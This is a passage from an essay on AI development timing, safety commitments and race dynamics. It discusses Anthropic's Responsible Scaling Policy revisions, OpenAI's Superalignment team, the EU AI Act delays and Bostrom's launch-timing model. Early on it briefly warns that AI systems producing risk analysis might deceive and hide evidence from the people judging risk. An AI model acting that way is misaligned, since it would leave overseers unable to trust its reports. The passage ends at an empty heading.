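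- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without AI's help, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81. A safety team then has six months instead of a year to prepare for the next generation of models. Waiting helps only if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up everything else.

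Some safety work can't speed up much. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Legislatures also don't pass laws faster because AI agents are writing code faster.

A company that puts off its safety research until AI can automate it may also be relying on the systems it is worried about to assess the risk. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once research is automated, AI systems might produce much of the analysis people use to judge risk. The same systems might be good at deception and at hiding evidence. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous", and Thomas lists automating alignment research among the uses of *slower* development, so he evidently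 doesn't see it as a substitute for time.

There may still be a useful period in which AI can do much of the safety research but can't yet do serious harm. The argument for waiting depends on that period existing and lasting long enough, and nobody knows how long it would last.

### A worked example

The following illustration of a premature commitment uses made-up numbers and leaves out most of what makes real decisions difficult.

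A developer has two possible designs for a safe system, each equally likely to be the right one. The right design is worth V. If the developer waits, it will learn which design is right, but the delay loses a fraction d of the value, so waiting is worth (1 − d)V. If it starts now, it picks one design and has a 50% chance of having to switch, at a cost of c. Starting now is therefore worth V − 0.5c on average. Starting now is better when

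V − 0.5c > (1 − d)V, which simplifies to c < 2dV.

With V set at 100, some cases look like this:

| Fraction lost by waiting (d) | Cost of switching (c) | Value of starting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 97.5 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Whether to start early usually depends more on how hard the first choice is to reverse than on how likely it is to be wrong. If the probability of a wrong first guess is p instead of one half, starting early wins when c < dV/p. Even a developer that is certain to guess wrong the first time should start now if switching costs less than the delay would. Raising p from one half to 1 only halves the switching cost below which starting early wins. The switching cost itself can vary far more than that, from abandoning a research paper to rebuilding a whole product line.

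The example assumes that the developer notices its mistake and wants to correct it. A company may keep a bad design because the design makes money and other people bear the risk. The example also assumes that waiting reveals the answer. If the only way to find out is to build something, a developer that waits learns nothing unless somebody else builds it.

A company's promise to stop training when its models become dangerous reassures others only if breaking it would hurt the company. Making the promise easy to reverse lets the company correct a mistake, but also removes most of the reason for making it.

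### Three commitments and what became of them

An early commitment can go wrong because the people who made it learn that they chose the wrong thing, as the argument for waiting predicts. It can also go wrong because they still think it was right but find it too expensive to keep when their competitors haven't done the same. Waiting doesn't help with the second problem, and may make it worse if the competition gets fiercer.

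OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that date. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

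The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had disbanded it amid resignations and accusations that the company was putting product launches ahead of safety. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that the team never came close to getting 20%.

OpenAI's commitment doesn't look like one that came too early. If OpenAI had promised computing power before anyone knew how to use it for safety research, the team would probably have left some of it unused. According to Fortune, the team asked for more and didn't get it. OpenAI abandoned the plan less than a quarter of the way through its four years, so experiments hadn't shown it to be wrong, and OpenAI never really tested the very ambitious deadline. Competition for chips inside the company is a better explanation, and the rush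 to launch products probably contributed to that competition, though this account rests on anonymous sources.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a more complicated case. The first version, of 19 September 2023, relied on if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left later levels mostly blank until it knew more about the models they would apply to. If its models got ahead of its safeguards, it would pause. These are the main changes since:

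| Date | What Anthropic did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Moved the interval between full tests from three months to six, and stopped relying on tests specified in advance | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing, and fixed tests may miss new risks |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
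| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders | The main threats at that level don't depend on such people stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause, and separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry | Thresholds were ambiguous, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to take the strictest measures alone |
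| July 2026 | Ruled that the research threshold is not met if AI progress as a whole isn't speeding up, however much AI contributes | Progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating |

The 2024 changes fit the argument for waiting. Anthropic had fixed details before anybody knew how to test models properly, and some of those details turned out badly. In its record of the policy's changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and says the delay improved them. These mistakes were easy to correct, so by the calculation above the early start was reasonable. The May 2025 change is harder to judge because Anthropic narrowed the security requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but its explanation is plausible.

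In February 2026, Anthropic faced both problems of having chosen its thresholds too early. It said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but a company can't make that case very well if it isn't sure whether it has reached one.

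The pledge to pause was different because Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for dropping it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. But it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge in anticipation of this problem.

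Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new, more flexible system with tying oneself to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, so the image works better as an argument for the old policy. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes inside Anthropic, thinks the old policy's specific commitments were a mistake in the first place and prefers public goals that the company aspires to meet.

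GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing protections when it dropped the pledge. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to give researchers time to develop new protections, and Amodei said he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic was not obliged to delay the model, so this is some evidence that a company can be careful without a binding promise. However, six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic chose when to make it.

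The third commitment is a law, the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Its duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems include managing risks, keeping technical records and making sure that people can oversee the system. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month.

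The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. Legislators had promised the standards by a certain date, but the bodies writing them fell behind, so the Act's dates, at least, came too early. Competition was also a factor. The delay was part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of regulation on European business, and the leaders of dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause. They were worried about costs and about falling behind other economies, which isn't the same as a race to build the most powerful AI. The Act's high-risk rules can apply to systems far from the frontier, such as hiring tools.

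Nobody knows yet whether the duties themselves are mistaken, because providers have not had to follow them. A better example of guessing wrong is the Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations, which was fairly easy because the Act hadn't passed yet.

OpenAI's pledge seems to have failed because the company wanted the chips for other things, and the EU's dates slipped mainly because they were too early. Anthropic's policy had both problems, in different parts. Waiting would have avoided some badly designed tests and an unrealistic starting date, but it would not have given OpenAI's safety team its chips.

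### Commitments with conditions

A common remedy is the conditional commitment, which takes effect only when a stated capability appears. A developer decides now what would count as dangerous and how it would respond, but postpones the expensive measures until a model reaches that point. In the worked example's terms, the developer avoids having to switch away from a wrong guess, and loses less by waiting because it already has a plan.

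The original Responsible Scaling Policy applied this idea to one company, and *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a GovAI proposal from the same month, applied it to several. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the capability, take precautions, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. This also addresses the fear of being the only one to stop, provided the others keep their word.

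Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets conditions that depend on competitors as well as capabilities. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that meets the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions. People worry most about a race when it is close and rivals are careless. In that situation the policy doesn't require a delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

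Conditional commitments depend on someone noticing that the condition has been met, which proved difficult in 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the wording of Anthropic's investor filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model probably did not meet its threshold for automated research. The next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

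METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. If the old pledge had still applied to this threshold, whether Anthropic had to stop might have depended on a difference of 0.03 in a number that nobody can measure that precisely.

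A company can also interpret the response it promised generously. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause and quoting their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of a model with critical risks that it could not reduce. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had just declared one of its models, Astra, to be at its critical threshold. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but showed no interest in an extended pause and still intended to release Astra soon. That may be consistent with the promise, since OpenAI decides what counts as a strong safeguard.

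A more basic objection is that whoever makes a conditional commitment can rewrite it before the condition is met. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and less than nine months later announced that it had met the research threshold. It had also revised the definition of that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed it. This doesn't show bad faith, since Anthropic gave reasons for both changes and said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a commitment to correct it or to avoid having to keep it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, which the board then approves. They must consult the trust that helps oversee the company and publish the new version by the day it takes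 effect, but no regulator or competitor has to agree.

Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. A law could give them that power, and a company couldn't rewrite the law alone. But legislators could change it, perhaps quickly. In the EU, they postponed the high-risk duties only about eight months after the Commission proposed the delay.

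## The case for careful developers building first

Promises and laws only work if other people keep to them. Someone who doubts that they will may decide to build the technology instead, so that at least one of the leading developers is careful. The argument for doing this goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever careful people do.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how carefully its developers build it.
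3. Only developers at the frontier can study the systems that matter, set norms for the industry and get a proper hearing from governments.
4. Careful people should therefore build powerful AI themselves.

The case depends most on the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway. If that is false, a careful developer may create a danger that people would otherwise have faced much later, or never. Even if it is true, a careful company that brings the technology forward by five years leaves everyone five fewer years for safety research. A new company also doesn't remove any of the existing ones. It has to reach the decisive system before they do or make them safer, so the case also depends heavily on whether it can set norms for them.

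The claim that care matters is less controversial. Amodei thinks the odds of disaster depend on what safeguards developers put in place, how well they can see what is happening inside a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The main dissenters think nobody is close to knowing how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect that building one would almost certainly lead to doom, so they think it makes little difference who does it first.

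### Racing against nanotechnology

The argument is older than today's AI companies. In the late 1990s it circulated among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They wanted to build AI before anyone developed nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. They feared that such machines would copy themselves until they consumed everything on Earth (the "grey goo" scenario), or that armies would use them in a "nanowar".

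In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, but thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to superhuman levels. These figures appear in den Otter (1999), *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a reply on the Extropians mailing list. On those dates, an AI that might save humanity would arrive at least five years too late unless someone sped up its development.

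In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a plan for reaching the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", and he wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He had first put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, but recent breakthroughs had led him to move the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. His best guess was that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. This would pay for two programmers, including himself.

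The deadline shaped the rest of the plan. Yudkowsky thought a private effort would probably be too slow, so he wanted to create an AI industry that would grow as fast as the Web had. He also wanted supporters to be ready to fight AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed. And he didn't think "we can afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of superhuman intelligence emerged. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he decided that a small private team might be enough without the industry.

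In a 2002 article on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would reduce other dangers. He reasoned that superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also saw friendly AI as a defence against grey goo, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny" to look after humanity while people developed dangerous technologies.

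den Otter told Yudkowsky in 1999 that he was overestimating nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimating superintelligence. His motives were not especially public-spirited, since he wanted to delay superintelligence until he could become one himself. But he was right about nanotechnology. No nanowar had happened by 2015, and machines of the kind Yudkowsky feared still don't exist. If the plan had worked, its supporters would have launched a superintelligence they hadn't been picky about, in order to escape a danger that wasn't coming.

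### The race to the top

In the modern version, the rival is another AI developer, either a less careful company or an authoritarian state. This threat is much easier to verify than the threat from nanotechnology was, because several companies are building powerful AI.

Amodei entered the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and by 2016 was asking himself whether he should work in it. He concluded that a company could reduce the overall risk from AI, including the risk from other companies' models, by building the technology carefully. This is the reasoning behind his "race to the top", in which a careful company influences its rivals rather than rushing to build safe AI before they build unsafe AI. He expects the company to do this by publishing safety techniques that rivals can adopt, following practices that attract talented people whom rivals also want to hire,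 and publishing analyses of the risks that help the public oversee the whole industry.

His example comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But the claim comes from someone with a stake in the theory, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The method should also work best for practices that applicants care about and can see. A company's security against spies, for instance, is hard to judge from outside.

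Anthropic gave four reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for thinking that safety research needs frontier models:

- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
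- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence.

These are good reasons to work with large models, but they don't require having the best one. Anthropic said it worried that careful researchers would end up with systems "far behind the frontier", and a company six months behind its rivals would avoid that. The argument for leading comes from the race to the top. Amodei writes that it works to some extent from behind but better from the front, where a company can pull others along with more force. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field. So the research argument supports staying close to the leader. Only the hope of influencing rivals supports being the leader, and that position is also the most likely to make them hurry.

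A careless company is dangerous because its AI might go wrong, but an authoritarian state might use an AI that works perfectly to control people. Getting there first or slowing the state down would help prevent this, but building carefully would not, and the need to be first rewards speed. Amodei says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China while negotiating with it about safety. If the restrictions work, they give companies in democracies time to be careful, but if they fail, fear of China becomes an argument against the slower pace he now recommends.

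A company with a frontier model knows things that government officials need to know, but it also sells the product they might regulate. Amodei complains that when Anthropic warns about risks and asks for regulation, people accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture its regulators. An outside expert may know less but doesn't face the accusation of regulatory capture.

People who doubt that anyone can prevent the technology have a fair amount of support, some of it from surprising sources. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan quotes Yudkowsky as unable to see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. Yudkowsky and Soares now propose a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. That may be politically unlikely, but large data centres are much easier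 to find than ordinary computers. The number of frontier developers in 2026 also makes it more credible that somebody will build the technology anyway. But each developer that joins makes that outcome more likely, so the argument is better at justifying staying in the field than having joined it.

### The cost of delay

Another reason to build soon is that people are dying of diseases that advanced AI might help cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how much risk would be worth accepting for this kind of medical progress.

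He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and disease, which account for most of the 170,000 deaths every day. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die without the operation. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but may die first.

The paper considers only the interests of people who are alive now. On this view, human extinction is bad because it would kill them, and the loss of all future generations doesn't count. The paper's argument depends heavily on this restriction. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, already lists the point that this perspective favours speed.

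In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. These are limits for people who care only about their average number of years, and few people would bet their lives on those terms.

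The more useful model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
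| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But the model assumes that 2.5% of people die in that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also leads to the deaths of about 2% of people. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best delay is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's wait lowers it by 5 points, while little more than 1% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch, so it's worth waiting much longer. The best delay is also short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it's very slow, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

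More generally, if m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards and k the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

With a 10% yearly reduction, k is about 0.105 and the answer is about 19%.

The result is very sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same risk of death every year. But most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the launch threshold from about 19% to 6%, and lengthens the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to almost eleven years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years. The model's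 case for short delays therefore looks weaker than its table suggests.

A later version of the model supports building quickly and then pausing, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, much as Amodei argues about current models. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year. The best pause before launch is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If developers can also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the 20% case is to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

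That advice assumes that someone can pause. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use up its lead taking extra precautions, but that any lead is now only a few months. A 3.6-month pause might fit within that lead, but a 1.3-year pause would need an agreement with competitors or a law.

Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis sets aside future generations, although he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from their point of view if they reduced existential risk. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. In his models, one decision-maker can choose the launch date, which nobody can do in reality, and he says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. When a reader objected to the paper's narrow ethics, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue this was the correct view, but that it might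 be part of a more plausible one. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

An earlier model in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) poses a problem for the race-to-the-top argument. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A careful company that shares its safety methods might therefore reduce the risk just enough for a selfish rival to launch earlier. Sharing them would still help if the rival was going to launch anyway.

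### Who counts as careful

Anyone who believes they are careful can use the argument for building first. If five groups each expect to be the safest, all five can use it to justify building, but at least four of them are wrong about being the safest. Founders who overestimate their own caution are also more likely to go ahead than those with realistic doubts.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Amodei of seeing himself as "a kind of superhero" and suspects that glory and ambition motivate him more than money does. This is mostly a guess about Amodei's character, based largely on the last paragraph of an essay. Häggström makes a better point when he argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Bostrom answered a similar complaint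 from a reader with an analogy to surgery, saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision but that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it.

Amodei responds to the problem of self-judgement by letting other people judge. Besides bringing outside evaluators into Anthropic, he wants laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. This is a real concession, since evaluators who see a company's internal work can contradict its view of itself. But these checks apply to companies already building AI, so they can't help a founder decide beforehand whether to start.

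A company that starts out careful may also become less so. It needs investors to pay for its chips, the investors want a return, and that return depends on customers who can switch to a rival with a better model. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Core views on AI safety*, found Anthropic's case unpersuasive partly because it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives. He thought the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim to resist them needed much more justification. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

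Amodei answers the question about other companies by pointing to recruitment. He agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But the company's leaders have to choose each sacrifice, while pressure from competitors continues regardless.

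Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In 2023 Anthropic said it would then gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques would fail, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. But it warned that in this case AI might still look safe until very powerful systems existed. A company waiting for clear evidence could therefore keep building for years, while more and more people came to depend on it continuing.

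## The case that urgency starts and speeds races

People who argue for careful builders take a race as given and ask who should be in it. Some critics think the people raising the alarm help create the race. They could do this by advertising the technology, persuading rivals that a race has begun, making developers afraid to stop and check their work, or making development look safe enough to continue.

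### Warnings as advertisements

Anyone who warns that AI might let someone take over the world also spreads the idea that it might be possible. Most people hear a danger, but a few hear an opportunity, especially if they think they could manage the danger. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the American security think tank CNAS, reported that this view was by then commonplace in the world's capitals.

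Fear that AI will escape human control can become a reason to build it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a June 2024 essay, he urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on alignment. They object that this assumes the government would want to use its lead that way, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay was reportedly influential in Washington, but that doesn't show it caused the recommendation.

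Japan's biological weapons programme before the Second World War may be an older case. A reader discussing *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on mistaken arms races, mentions that the programme supposedly began because Western writers were warning about germ warfare and calling for a ban, which led the Japanese to assume that Western countries had programmes of their own. This would be a very good example if true, but the reader gives no source.

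A working weapon or product probably attracts more builders than a warning. Stalin authorised a Soviet atomic project in 1942 but greatly increased its resources after the United States bombed Hiroshima, as *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) describes. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that millions of people can try should attract more competitors than an essay about extinction.

A more cynical version of the argument is that companies spread the fear deliberately. An opinion piece in Raconteur, a business magazine, calls fearmongering a feature of the AI business model that keeps the money coming in. Some investors may well be impressed by a product that frightens its makers. But AI became more useful as the warnings grew louder, so it's hard to tell how much of the investment was due to the fear.

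### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of an AI race from the risks of talking about one. They thought either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

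Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a stronger position. In a 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Many prominent people who promote the story also stand to gain from it, through investments or looser regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies repeating it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, but the article draws on research Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view.

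American officials use the race with China as a reason to accept risk. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President JD Vance has warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI, and Senator Ted Cruz has used competition with China to argue against burdening developers with rules. This is fairly direct evidence that race talk affects policy, although people who dislike regulation might have opposed it anyway. At least some officials also seem to believe what they say. Axios reported that President Biden's senior staff were "unusually blunt in private" about calculating every move on AI to keep China from winning.

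They may still be wrong about China. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed signs that no national race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and many developers were publishing their models' weights for anyone to use. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that the United States and China were racing, though their claim about China covered only what it says and does in public. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

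### Fear of being beaten

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to outrace nanotechnology. By late 2002 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008).

He later realised that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous if they had worked at all. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of making AI friendly, but he carried on. One reason he gives is that saying "I'm not ready to write code" lowers a person's status among AGI researchers, who respect people with a working program or at least a company that's about to write one. The other is that he hadn't really believed he could fail, even though his careful arguments for going ahead at full speed took account of the risk of a fundamental mistake.

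He suspects that other AGI researchers have the same problem. They can easily imagine reading in the newspaper that somebody else got there first, or running out of venture capital, but the possibility that their own mistake kills six billion people is less real to them. So when someone says that a delay for safety would let a careless project win, he thinks the argument comes more from fear of losing than from a comparison of the two risks. He concluded that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful project in the field can be much too careless to survive.

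This is one man's memory of his own thinking, and he admits that it's unsafe to say what other people are thinking. But it shows an error that careful people can make, and that error is especially awkward for companies that justify themselves by comparison with their rivals.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected a solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety beforehand was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. That reply is decisive for a group whose own AGI would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't address Legg's worry that a group without a solution will finish first anyway, unless that group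 can adopt the careful group's methods, as a third reader suggested.

### Safety work as a licence

Some people worried about AI risk think that technical safety research can make things worse. One version of their argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, since it attracts investment and helps with their research.
2. Companies with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
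3. Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without laws to enforce them, mostly the cautious companies adopt the safeguards that researchers recommend.

Every new safeguard then slows only the cautious companies. Because a lead tends to grow, even a small delay could eventually put a reckless company far ahead. To address this, the argument's proponent suggests more work on policy, ideally without cutting research.

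The second premise is the weakest. The leading companies have remained about equally capable despite treating safety quite differently, which suggests that caution has done little to hold companies back so far. Some safety research also makes models easier to sell. The argument is strongest for safeguards that take a lot of time or money, such as long tests before a launch, which are also the ones lawmakers would have most reason to require.

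A second version of the argument is that safety work can make AI look safer than it is. AI companies depend on employees, customers, investors and regulators, any of whom could turn against them after a disaster. A safety team reassures these people. If nobody can make large general-purpose models safe at the pace companies are building them, the team achieves almost nothing except making the company look responsible, which helps it keep building them.

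This argument relies heavily on the claim that the research can't succeed. Critics reply that imperfect methods may hold for long enough to get useful safety research out of AI systems. They also expect companies to take early signs of trouble more seriously when people who worry about catastrophe work there. And a team that monitors dangerous capabilities might make its company look *less* safe, in time for outsiders to act. The other side answers that a monitoring team is great marketing, because its work shows customers how powerful the product might become. Both effects can follow from the same disclosure, as when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own danger threshold for automated research. The announcement was hardly reassuring, but it also showed investors that AI was speeding up the company's work.

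The best reply is that investors and regulators mostly can't tell a good safety team from a mediocre one. If a team's existence is enough to reassure them, doing worse research would lose the benefits of the research but leave the reassurance in place. The argument therefore counts against safety teams that are mainly for show, and against treating a team's existence as evidence of safety. It is a much weaker reason for a good researcher to stop working.

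### The atomic bomb

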